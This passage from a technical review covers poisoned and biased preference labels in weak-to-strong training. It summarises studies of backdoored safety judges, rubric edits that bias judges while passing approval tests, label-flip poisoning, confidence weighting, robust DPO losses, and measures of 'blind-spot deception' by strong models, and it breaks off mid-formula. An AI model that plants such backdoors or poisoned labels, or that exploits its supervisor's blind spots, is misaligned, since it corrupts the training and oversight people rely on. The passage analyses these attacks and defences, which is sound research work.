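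Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for a small Llama model that screens prompts for safety. The model then passed 82.9% of unsafe prompts containing the trigger as safe, up from 45.0% before the poisoning. This poisoning was harder to detect because the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%.

*BadJudge*'s main experiments test the judge's decisions but don't train another model on them. A strong model could inherit the backdoor only if some of the responses the judge labels contain the trigger. Otherwise, the hidden rule never applies and the labels look normal. An attacker would therefore also need to get the trigger into those responses. The poisoning in the annotator experiment doesn't need a trigger, because ordinary dangerous requests are enough to cause the error.

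### A bias that did reach the trained model

A judge can be biased through its rubric as well as through corrupted labels. A rubric is a written description of what makes a response better, and large judges usually follow one. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who can edit only the rubric can change which responses the judge prefers without lowering its score on the test used to approve it.

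Their attacker had small labelled samples from two datasets, one used to approve the rubric and the other representing the data the judge would later work on. The attacker could try up to 30 candidate rubrics to find one that maintained the judge's accuracy on the first dataset and lowered it on the second. The judge was Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.

In the worst safety case, the judge's agreement with the reference labels fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second dataset but rose slightly on the approval dataset, from 68.6% to 70.6%. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points. The new rubrics didn't look like sabotage, since both people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals in blind comparisons.

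Ding and colleagues then trained smaller models on the judge's labels, which *BadJudge* did not do. They had the judge label 20,000 pairs from each dataset twice, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one, and used DPO to train models on each set of labels. DeepSeek-V3 compared the models' responses. If the altered rubric had made no difference, models trained on its labels would have won about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on those labels won 40% to 43% of comparisons on helpfulness and 24% to 42% on harmlessness, depending on the training data and test prompts.

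DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics during the search, so it was not a completely independent judge. But separate reward models gave similar results, with win rates of around 40% on the second dataset.

The most worrying comparison uses only pairs from the approval dataset for harmlessness. On that dataset, the altered rubric had raised the judge's agreement with the reference labels from 67.4% to 69.1%, an improvement by the usual measure. But a model trained on the judge's new labels for pairs from the same source won only 33.7% of comparisons against the model trained on the old labels. Tao and Li's control experiment also indicated that two sets of labels can disagree with humans equally often and still produce very different models.

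This is good evidence that a deliberately biased labeller can pass its bias to a model through DPO, but only indirect evidence about weak annotators. The judge was larger than the models it trained, and its bias came from instructions rather than poisoned human labels. A small annotator that has to learn a bias from examples might learn it less accurately.

The bias also unexpectedly favored responses that engaged less with the question. For the question "Do you cheat when playing games?", the judge with the original harmlessness rubric preferred a response explaining why cheating is unfair to other players. With the altered rubric, it preferred a bare denial, on the grounds that engaging less was safer. Models trained on labels from the altered rubric learned to refuse or give very short replies even to harmless questions. DeepSeek-V3 rated the models trained with the original rubric as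 more responsive and no riskier, so in this case the attack on safety labels made the models less useful without making them more dangerous.

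## Whether the annotator's confidence reveals its errors

Confidence weighting protects the strong model only if the annotator's wrong labels tend to have smaller score gaps than its right ones. If the wrong labels tend to have larger gaps, weighting gives them more influence than they would have without it.

### When weighting protects and when it backfires

Suppose the annotator labels 1,000 pairs and gets 900 right, and the right labels have an average weight of 0.4. If the 100 wrong labels have an average weight of $w$, their share of the total weight is

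$$\frac{100w}{100w + 900 \times 0.4}$$

Without weighting, the wrong labels make up 10% of the total. Their share falls to 2.7% with $w = 0.1$ and rises to 20% with $w = 0.9$. If $w$ is also 0.4, their share stays at 10%.

Which case applies depends on how the errors arose. In the earlier example, people prefer the better response 80% of the time and safety pairs make up a fifth of the data. On pairs with intact labels, an ideal annotator learns a probability of 0.8, which gives a weight of 0.6. If 60% of the safety labels flip, the annotator learns 0.44 for those pairs. It then labels all of them wrongly, but with a weight of only 0.12, so the wrong labels make up 4.8% of the total weight instead of 20%. If every safety label flips, the annotator learns 0.2, and weighting gives no protection because the wrong labels have the same weight of 0.6 as the right ones.

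Every safety label is still wrong, so even the low weight of 4.8% only slows the strong model's learning of the wrong preference.

### Weighting under poisoning

In Afzali and colleagues' poisoning experiment, CW-DPO scored 0.8 points below WS-DPO at 5% poisoning, about 1 point above it at 10% and 15%, and 2.9 points above it at 20%. This is surprising because every safety label in the human-labelled set was wrong, so CW-DPO's weighting should have helped little. It should also have helped less as the poisoning ratio rose, because more corrupted examples ought to make the annotator more confident in the wrong rule.

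One explanation is that the annotator stayed unsure about safety pairs even with many corrupted examples. Another is chance. Across three parts of the HH-RLHF test data, the standard deviations of GRA for WS-DPO and CW-DPO were 3.6 and 3.0 points with a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, and 1.9 and 4.4 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the poisoned models varied as much as the OPT model, the difference between the two methods would have a standard error of about

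$$\sqrt{\frac{3.6^2 + 3.0^2}{3}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

The calculation gives almost the same result for Qwen, so the largest gap under poisoning is about one standard error. The true standard error may be somewhat smaller because both methods were tested on the same prompts, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

The two methods also train their annotators differently, so CW-DPO may have done better because its Bradley-Terry annotator made fewer mistakes. A run with the Bradley-Terry annotator and no weights would separate the two explanations. Comparing the average weights of the right and wrong labels on the safety pairs would test more directly whether the weights protect against wrong labels.

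The evidence for relying on confidence is stronger on clean data. Afzali and colleagues trained strong models with ordinary DPO on only the 30% of pairs where the annotator was most confident. Compared with training on all the annotator's labels, this raised GRA, averaged over the three HH-RLHF datasets, from 66.7 to 70.0 for OPT and from 60.8 to 66.9 for Qwen. The confident labels may have been more useful because they were right more often, or because the two responses differed more in quality, which would make each pair more informative.

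### What "well-calibrated" would mean

Afzali and colleagues call their weight "a well-calibrated confidence score bounded between 0 and 1". The formula guarantees the bounds, but calibration has to be tested. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a calibrated annotator gives the chosen response a 73% probability on each of 1,000 pairs, humans should prefer that response on about 730 of them.

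The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by probability, then compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose an annotator predicts 60% on 600 pairs and is right on 55% of them, and predicts 90% on another 400 and is right on 70%. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 20 = 11$ percentage points.

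The formula can't guarantee calibration because its weights depend on the scale of the annotator's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change which response the annotator picks in each pair or how often it agrees with humans, but it turns a gap of 0.3 into a gap of 3 and raises the weight from 0.15 to 0.91. The original and rescaled annotators both produce weights between 0 and 1, but at most one of them can be calibrated.

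A quick check of calibration doesn't need bins, because a calibrated annotator that agrees with humans on a share $a$ of pairs must have an average weight of $2a - 1$. The Bradley-Terry annotators agreed with humans on about 63% to 69% of pairs, so if they are calibrated, their average weights should be between 0.26 and 0.38. Afzali and colleagues plotted the weights of annotators trained on five datasets and found that four of the distributions looked broadly similar, while UltraFeedback's looked different. They did not compare the weights with how often the annotators were right.

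Weighting can work even when the annotator is badly calibrated, as long as wrong labels tend to have lower weights. For example, if 900 right labels have a weight of 0.4 and 100 wrong ones have a weight of 0.1, the average weight is 0.37, which corresponds to an average confidence of 68.5%. The annotator is right on 90% of pairs, so it is badly calibrated, but weighting still reduces the influence of its mistakes.

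Calibration guarantees some protection if the weights vary, though it may be modest. Suppose a calibrated annotator gives half its labels a weight of 0.1 and the other half a weight of 0.5. It is right on 55% of the first half and 75% of the second. Wrong labels then make up 35% of all labels but 28% of the total weight.

Calibration varies widely among other reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was right on 69.6% of a standard benchmark, and 5.2% for the paper's best model, which was right on 90.9%. When Thies and colleagues tested reward models on choosing the best of four responses, the better-calibrated ones also tended to score higher on the benchmark. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

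*WildReward* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. It used half of a test set to fit two parameters that turn score differences into probabilities, and the average error on the other half was below 3%. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the largest score differences raised accuracy to 87%. A developer with some spare human labels could calibrate a weak annotator in the same way.

However, those spare labels have to be clean. An annotator trained on poisoned labels could be perfectly calibrated against other labels with the same poisoning. If nine in ten labels in both sets favour the dangerous response, a prediction of 90% would be calibrated, and the annotator's weight of 0.8 would reinforce the attack. The same problem arises when crowd workers consistently make honest mistakes, such as preferring responses with broken links.

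### Examples of confident disagreement

Afzali and colleagues also looked at pairs where the annotator contradicted the human label. They argue that confident disagreements deserve high weights because they are clearly distinguishable, and give four examples with weights above 0.9.

Two of the annotator's choices are easy to defend. When someone asked which foods curb the appetite, it chose a response that named salads, whole grains, beans and nuts over one about drinking water and exercising. For red ant stings, it chose advice about a cold compress over a rambling warning about creams and allergies.

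The annotator's other two choices are harder to defend. Someone asked how to tie balloons to a neighbour's dog to make it "sail into the sky". The annotator chose a response advising the person to get proper training and experience first, while the human chose "I'm not very good at balloon launchers." The human's choice is odd, but the annotator's treats the plan as reasonable for someone with enough practice. The annotator's choice had a weight of 0.91. In the last example, someone wanted to avoid paying taxes, and the annotator preferred "You can download it from your browser" to a response with a web link, though neither is obviously better.

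The full conversations might settle these cases. HH-RLHF contains multi-turn conversations, and the examples seem to show only the first question. In the earlier example with two identical "You're welcome" responses, the question is about George Bush and Iraq, which makes sense only if other turns came in between.

The tax example has a weight of 0.9999, which implies that the annotator's estimated chance of error is about one in 20,000 for such pairs. At that rate, even 50,000 pairs with this weight would contain only two or three disagreements with humans. Finding one in a sample of four confident disagreements suggests that the annotator is overconfident, although four examples can't show by how much.

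A low weight doesn't make a pair harmless either. In one low-confidence example, someone asks how to hack into a bank account, and both responses offer criminal advice. The annotator chose the one that suggests tricking people with a fake shop, and the pair has a weight of 0.06. The pair therefore has little effect during DPO, but supervised fine-tuning has already trained the strong model to imitate the chosen response.

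### Errors that the annotator may not have passed on

A strong model can also make confident mistakes where its annotator was unsure. Osooli and colleagues call this blind-spot deception and measure it as a share of all the strong model's errors. Their confidence score $c$ runs from 0 to 1 and differs from the CW-DPO weight. It compares the average log-probability per token that a model gives to each response, and a score above 0.5 means the model favours the response humans preferred.

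An error counts as blind-spot deception if

$$c_{\text{strong}} < 0.5 - \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |c_{\text{weak}} - 0.5| < \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.25$, an error counts only if the strong model scores the human's choice below 0.25 and the weak model scores it between 0.25 and 0.75. For example, an error counts if the weak model gives the human's choice 0.52 and the strong model gives it 0.10. It doesn't count if both give it 0.10, because the strong model may have inherited the mistake.

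Osooli and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to label pairs for an 8-billion-parameter one. They took 15,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 15,000 from the Harmless half of HH-RLHF, and split each set into thirds for training the weak model, for it to label, and for testing. They used four combinations of training methods, none of which included DPO. The weak model learned through SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the strong model through SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a reward model trained on the weak labels guides the reinforcement learning.

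They also report a broader measure that includes confident errors the weak model shared. Subtracting the blind-spot share from this measure gives the last column, the errors on which both models were confidently wrong. All percentages are shares of the strong model's errors at $\tau = 0.25$.

| Dataset, weak → strong training | Variance of strong model's confidence | Blind-spot errors | Both confidently wrong |
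|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 45.7% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF, SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| HH-RLHF, SFT → RLAIF | 0.041 | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| HH-RLHF, RLHF → SFT | 0.025 | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF, RLHF → RLAIF | 0.050 | 7.3% | 22.7% |

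On HH-RLHF, when the strong model was trained with RLAIF, an SFT-trained weak model led to more blind-spot errors, while an RLHF-trained one led to more errors that both models made confidently. The strong model may have inherited these shared errors, but two Llama models could also make the same mistake because of similar pretraining, and some of the human labels may be wrong.

### Why variance tracks these errors

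The variance column comes from an attempt to explain when the errors occur. Osooli and colleagues start from the misfit, here the average squared difference between the two models' rewards, and split it into bias, variance and covariance:

$$\text{misfit} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{Var}_{\text{strong}} + \text{Var}_{\text{weak}} - 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{strong, weak}}$$

Bias is the difference between the two models' average rewards, and covariance measures how far their rewards rise and fall together. They prove that the strong model's error is at most

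$$\left(\sqrt{\text{weak model's error}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}}\right)^2$$

A larger misfit allows a larger error here, whereas a larger misfit guaranteed an improvement in Charikar and colleagues' result, which needed stronger assumptions about the student.

Osooli and colleagues used confidence scores because some of the models have no explicit reward. Across eight settings, the strong model's variance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with blind-spot errors, compared with 0.83 for the error bound and 0.60 for the covariance. Without the extreme PKU-SafeRLHF setting, the correlation with variance was still 0.89. They suggest variance as an early warning sign, but note that the result is exploratory with only eight settings. There is also a counterexample in HH-RLHF, where the setting with the highest variance (0.050) doesn't have the highest share of blind-spot errors.

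Part of the correlation is arithmetic. If a model's confidence scores are all close to 0.5, their variance is low and none can be below 0.25, so the model cannot make a blind-spot error. As the scores spread out, some errors will become confident ones, whatever the cause.

This matters because the strong models were close to guessing by this measure, with errors on 2,339 to 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs (47% to 56%). A model that guesses but has widely spread scores will often be confidently wrong, and about as often confidently right. To show that the confident errors are special, the researchers would need to compare them with equally confident correct answers on pairs where the weak model is unsure.

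The definition of a blind spot is also loose on PKU-SafeRLHF. The weak model's scores there had a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 to 0.13, so a band of 0.25 on either side of 0.5 covers nearly all pairs, and almost any confident error by the strong model would count as a blind spot. Osooli and colleagues got the weak labels by asking the weak model which response was better, without using the confidence score, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that the model was unsure when it gave its label.

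### Is it deception?

The idea comes from *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which examined what a strong model gives up when it has to learn two conflicting goals, and whether it would make mistakes where its weak supervisor couldn't notice them.

Yang and colleagues trained a weak model on 4,000 harmlessness pairs and had it label another 4,000 for a strong model. In one version, the strong model also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled helpfulness pairs. In another, an extra loss pushed it further towards the harmful response whenever it already favoured that response. They looked at the test pairs that the strong model got right without this conflicting training and wrong with it.

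The deception score is the share of these lost answers that fall in cases where, after training on correct labels, the strong model gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.75 and the weak model does not. In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the weak model was the smallest GPT-2. They rose as the gap in capability widened. The same pattern appeared when the strong model received only the weak model's choices and not its probabilities.

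Yang and colleagues suggest that strong models can perceive what their supervisors don't know and prefer to make mistakes there, but their case study has a simpler explanation. For a question about stealing electricity, the weak model gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43. A strong model gave it 0.99 when trained on correct labels but only 0.53 when trained on the weak model's labels, and this fell to 0.30 when helpfulness data were added.

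The model that stopped getting the answer right had barely learned it. Its log-odds fell by about 0.97. The same fall would take a probability of 0.90 to 0.77, and the answer would still be right. Where the weak model is unsure, its labels give the strong model little to learn from, so any competing goal will change those answers first. This can happen even if the strong model has learned nothing about its supervisor.

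In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the strong model only labels that were correct and that the weak model was confident about, and the deception score did not improve. The strong model had no wrong harmlessness labels to learn from, so its remaining errors must have had another source. However, the score is a share, so it can stay high even if the number of lost answers falls.

They also weighted each pair by $|2M - 1|$, the same weight CW-DPO uses, where $M$ is the weak model's probability for the correct response. This had little effect. One likely reason is that the strong model was learning from the weak model's probabilities, so labels near 0.5 were already changing it only slightly. Giving uncertain harmlessness pairs less weight also gives the helpfulness data more influence over those cases, when a developer worried about safety would want it to have less.

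"Deception" is a misleading name for these measurements, because it normally means causing someone to believe something false, usually on purpose. Neither study tests whether the strong model represents what its supervisor can check, or whether it would behave differently if the supervisor could check more. Osooli and colleagues say that their measure doesn't prove strategic intent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a conflicting goal, they can't separate active deception from the effect of more wrong labels in the areas the strong model knows. "Confident errors where the annotator is unsure" would be more accurate, and such errors would be dangerous even if they were unintended.

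## Training methods and checks that limit inherited errors

Confidence weighting only partly protects against wrong labels. A developer can also look for bad labels in the human-labelled set, change the strong model's training loss, combine several annotators, or check an annotator's choices against new human labels.

### Finding suspect pairs before the annotator learns from them

Nobody can reread 100,000 preference pairs, so finding bad labels requires a way to rank the pairs. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so people can often say what each one represents.

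They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then used the autoencoder to split each model's activity into 16,384 features. For each feature, they compared its total activity in the chosen responses, $h^+$, with its total in the rejected ones, $h^-$:

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of them. A pair ranks high if its chosen response shows more of the "safe" features, and fewer of the "unsafe" ones, than its rejected response.

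Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs and retraining raised the smaller model's score on a standard safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3, respectively. Removing more than 4% by rank brought no further improvement.

An attacker could also use the same ranking to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels on the highest-ranked 5% of pairs, the smaller model's safety score fell to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat rose slightly. Flipping a random 5% did almost no harm, leaving the safety score at 92.8. This is direct evidence that the harm from a given number of flips depends on which pairs are flipped.

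Shi and colleagues did not test whether the ranking finds pairs that someone else has poisoned. It probably would if most safety labels were right, because a pair with a harmful chosen response would rank low. But the method learns from the labels which features count as safe. In Afzali and colleagues' poisoning experiment, every safety label was wrong, so the method would probably treat unsafe features as safe and rank the poisoned pairs highest.

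A person reading the feature descriptions might notice the reversal, but this check isn't reliable. GPT-4o described the top feature in the original data as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet that feature was more active in the chosen responses, perhaps because refusals often mention the harm in the request.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, rDPO can cancel the effect on average. Let $\ell(y^+, y^-)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, $\ell(y^-, y^+)$ the loss with the label reversed, and $\varepsilon$ the assumed flip rate. The corrected loss is

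$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Take the earlier pair about bleach and ammonia, where the model's implicit reward favours the warning by 2 points. The ordinary loss is 0.127 if the label favours the warning and 2.127 if it favours the instructions. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, rDPO changes these to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.127 - 0.2 \times 2.127}{0.6} = -0.540 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 2.127 - 0.2 \times 0.127}{0.6} = 2.794$$

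If 80% of such labels are right, the average is $0.8 \times (-0.540) + 0.2 \times 2.794 = 0.127$, which equals the loss on a correct label.

The correction fails if the flips are concentrated on one kind of pair. Suppose the true flip rate for that kind is $e$, while the developer uses $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset. The average loss on those pairs is then

$$\frac{1-e-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(\text{right label}) + \frac{e-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(\text{wrong label})$$

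The wrong label drops out only if $e = \varepsilon$. In the earlier example, 60% of safety labels are flipped, or 12% of all labels. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.12 gives the wrong safety label a weight of 0.63 and the right one 0.37, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 under ordinary DPO, so the correction makes the error slightly worse.

It does more damage when the annotator gets every safety pair wrong. Those wrong labels make up 20% of all labels in the example, so the developer might set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. At the start of training, each wrong safety label would then push the strong model with a strength of 0.83 instead of 0.5.

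rDPO has shown little benefit even when labels are flipped at random. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs, some with randomly flipped labels, and gave rDPO the true flip rate. They measured how often GPT-4o-mini judged the model's responses more helpful than a reference response.

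| Win rate (%) | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

rDPO did no better than DPO. One likely reason is that random flips shrink a preference without reversing it, so ordinary DPO was already learning in the right direction.

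Afzali and colleagues tested rDPO on labels from unpoisoned weak annotators. Without confidence weights, rDPO had a lower average GRA than DPO, with 55.5 against 57.9 for a 13-billion-parameter OPT model and 74.6 against 74.8 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With confidence weights, rDPO scored higher than DPO by 2.4 points for OPT and 1.7 points for Qwen. These differences are small enough to be noise.

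### Losses that don't need the flip rate

The last row of the table comes from a symmetric loss, meaning one for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. Here $z$ is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. If labels flip at random with probability $e$, the average loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

For any flip rate $e$ below one half, the flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best model is the same as with clean labels. Training therefore doesn't require an estimate of $e$.

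The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, has this property and also removes the advantage that DPO gives to wrong labels as the model improves. On the bleach and ammonia pair, it pushes with strength 0.105 whether the label is right or wrong, so 88 right labels outweigh 12 wrong ones however strong the model's preference becomes.

With 40% of preference labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that advantage was present without added flips. Each figure is based on ten random seeds, but these varied only response generation, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

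A symmetric loss can't correct errors concentrated in certain pairs either. If the flip rate on those pairs is $e = 0.6$, the factor $1-2e$ is $-0.2$, and minimising the average loss on them trains the model towards the wrong response. Nishimori and colleagues assume that flips don't depend on a pair's content, but acknowledge that real errors often do.

### Reducing the weight of fragile pairs

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes GAPO, a method that tries to identify unreliable pairs during training. For each batch, GAPO finds the small change to the model's parameters that most reduces the average margin between chosen and rejected responses. It then measures how much that change reduces each pair's margin, and gives less weight to pairs whose margin falls a lot.

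Cho and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In one version they flipped labels at random. In the other they chose which labels to flip by response length, which trained the model to prefer shorter responses. Length-based flipping is a systematic label error, though less dangerous than flipped safety labels. Dr. DPO, in the middle row, is an earlier method designed for noisy labels.

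| Accuracy on test pairs (%) | No added flips | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | By length, 20% | By length, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 52.0 |

GAPO's lead over DPO grew only from 3.5 points with no added label flips to 4 points when 20% of labels were flipped based on length. With 40% flipped, the two scored the same, and both were close to chance.

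Dr. DPO shows that a method for handling random noise can fail on systematic errors. It beat DPO at every level of random flips but did worse than guessing once 20% of labels were flipped according to response length. Such a method may give less weight to labels that the model rates as unlikely, and a model that has learned the length bias will rate the correct labels as unlikely.

The weights themselves show how modest the correction is. In a separate run with 20% random flips, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight than clean ones by the end of the first pass over the data. Their share of the total weight was therefore

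$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.831}{0.2 \times 0.831 + 0.8} \approx 17.2\%$$

instead of 20%. Even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30.1% had flipped labels. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weight as a detector of wrong labels, and they offer no guarantee of robustness.

### A guarantee against a limited number of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do offer a guarantee, and against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They build on their earlier result for DPO with fixed features, in which the effect of a flip on the gradient depends only on how much the two responses' features differ:

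$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \phi(x_i, y_i^+) - \phi(x_i, y_i^-) \rVert$$

A developer can calculate the possible impact of every label flip before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. The Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could have the most impact. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest impact among $N$ pairs. If the attacker flips at most $K$ labels, the average gradient after trimming differs from the clean one by no more than

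$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction limits the harm from throwing away good pairs, and the second limits the harm from flips that survive the trimming. To extend the guarantee to the trained model, Yang and colleagues also assume that training stays within a bounded region around the starting point and that the remaining pairs carry information about every direction in which the model trains.

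The formula is less reassuring than it looks because the limit for Trim-K is always higher than the same kind of limit for ordinary DPO. Without any defence, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is only part of the first fraction.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and 500 flips, the 500 largest impacts average 0.15, and the next largest is 0.12. The limit is 0.0075 for ordinary DPO and 0.0198 for Trim-K. Trim-K's limit is higher because trimming reduces the attacker's part to 0.0063, but discarding good pairs could add 0.0135. A tighter version of the guarantee exists, but calculating it requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee does not show which method is better.

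The main experiments on Trim-K used a simple model trained on fixed text features from 160,000 pairs of Reddit responses, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest impact, the model trained with DPO diverged from one trained on clean data by 0.155, compared with 0.018 for Trim-K. This was the easiest case for the defence, because Trim-K removes the same pairs that the attacker flipped.

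One defence against a targeted attack was a penalty that kept the model near its starting point. Adding trimming to the penalty reduced divergence by 9.3%, from 0.130 to 0.118. In further tests on three datasets, the defences could do more harm than good if the attacker flipped less than about 20% of labels.

A developer also has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are wrong. The guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, but setting it too high discards good data. In safety data, the pairs with the largest impact may well be those that compare a clear refusal with a response giving dangerous instructions, which are the pairs the developer most needs to keep.

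### Several annotators and one corrupted dataset

A developer can also train several weak annotators and combine their labels. RAVEN, the method proposed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, learns how much to trust each one. If $g_i(x)$ is annotator $i$'s label, the strong model trains on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i\, g_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i = 1$$

Training starts with equal annotator weights $\theta_i$ and uses only the examples on which all annotators agree. It then uses all the examples, alternating between updating the strong model and adjusting the weights to bring the combined label closer to the strong model's predictions. In image tests, the most accurate annotator usually received the largest weight, although the method never used the correct labels.

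In the preference experiment, the team trained three Qwen annotators with 0.5 billion parameters on helpfulness data and had them label harmlessness data for a strong model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the responses. The strong model's win rate was 61.4% with one annotator, 62.7% with equal weights and 64.0% with RAVEN. A strong model trained on the original labels reached 67.0%, and RAVEN recovered 59% of the gap between the weak annotator and that model.

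These annotators differed only in their random seed. If all three had learned from the same poisoned set, they would probably have shared its error. Write each label as the right answer $f$, plus a shared error $c$ and an individual error $n_i$. The combined label is

$$\sum_i \theta_i (f + c + n_i) = f + c + \sum_i \theta_i n_i$$

Weights can reduce the individual errors, but $c$ stays the same no matter how the weights are chosen. The first stage could make things worse, because poisoned annotators may all agree that the dangerous response is better, and the strong model would learn from those pairs first.

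Splitting the human-labelled set by crowd worker or supplier might confine an attack to one annotator. RAVEN could then reduce that annotator's weight, but nobody has tested this on preferences. A random split wouldn't help, since each part would contain about the same share of corrupted labels.

### Letting the strong model trust its own predictions

Burns and colleagues tried a different way to limit copying, which they called an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the strong model partly on the weak label and partly on its own current answer:

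$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, g) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ is the strong model's probability, $g$ is the weak label, and $\hat f$ is the strong model's prediction rounded to one answer or the other. A larger $\alpha$ gives the strong model's answer more influence.

Suppose the annotator prefers the bleach instructions, and the strong model assigns them a 10% probability of being the better response, which rounds to 0. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the combined target is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$, so training raises the probability to at most 25% and the model still ranks the warning higher. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the target is 0.75. Once the probability passes 50%, the model's rounded answer changes from 0 to 1, and both parts of the loss then favour the instructions.

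The method helps only if the strong model's own answer is already right. In this pipeline, the strong model is first trained to imitate the annotator's chosen responses, and that training may already have shifted its answers towards the error. DPO's implicit rewards also start at zero, so the developer has no initial preference to rely on unless they measure the strong model's preferences in some other way.

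The confidence loss had little effect in the RAVEN team's tests under distribution shift. It raised average image accuracy from 46.8% to 47.2% and slightly lowered accuracy on customer reviews for all three pairs of language models. The team left it out of the preference tests because it did not fit that set-up.

ANCHOR also relies on what the strong model learned in pretraining.

### What refinement can't recover

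Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that the usual methods of combining weak labels with the strong model's own knowledge can't, in general, remove the error entirely if both sources are biased.

Training on a mixture of weak labels and the strong model's own answers does not remove the error when both are biased in the same direction. Suppose the right answer is 10, the weak labels average 11 and the strong model's answers average 12. Any mixture will average between 11 and 12, and more data will only make that wrong average more precise. If the biases ran in opposite directions, some mixture would cancel them, but finding it would require knowing the right answer.

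Label refinement uses the weak labels less directly. The strong model reads examples labelled by the weak one, works out what kind of answer they call for, and writes new answers. In Somerstep and colleagues' theory, each kind of answer is a hidden concept $k$, such as "do what the user asks" or "put safety first". If $q(k' \mid x)$ is the right mix of concepts for a prompt and $P(k \mid x, k')$ is the chance of inferring $k$ when $k'$ is correct, the refined answers follow the mix

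$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k')$$

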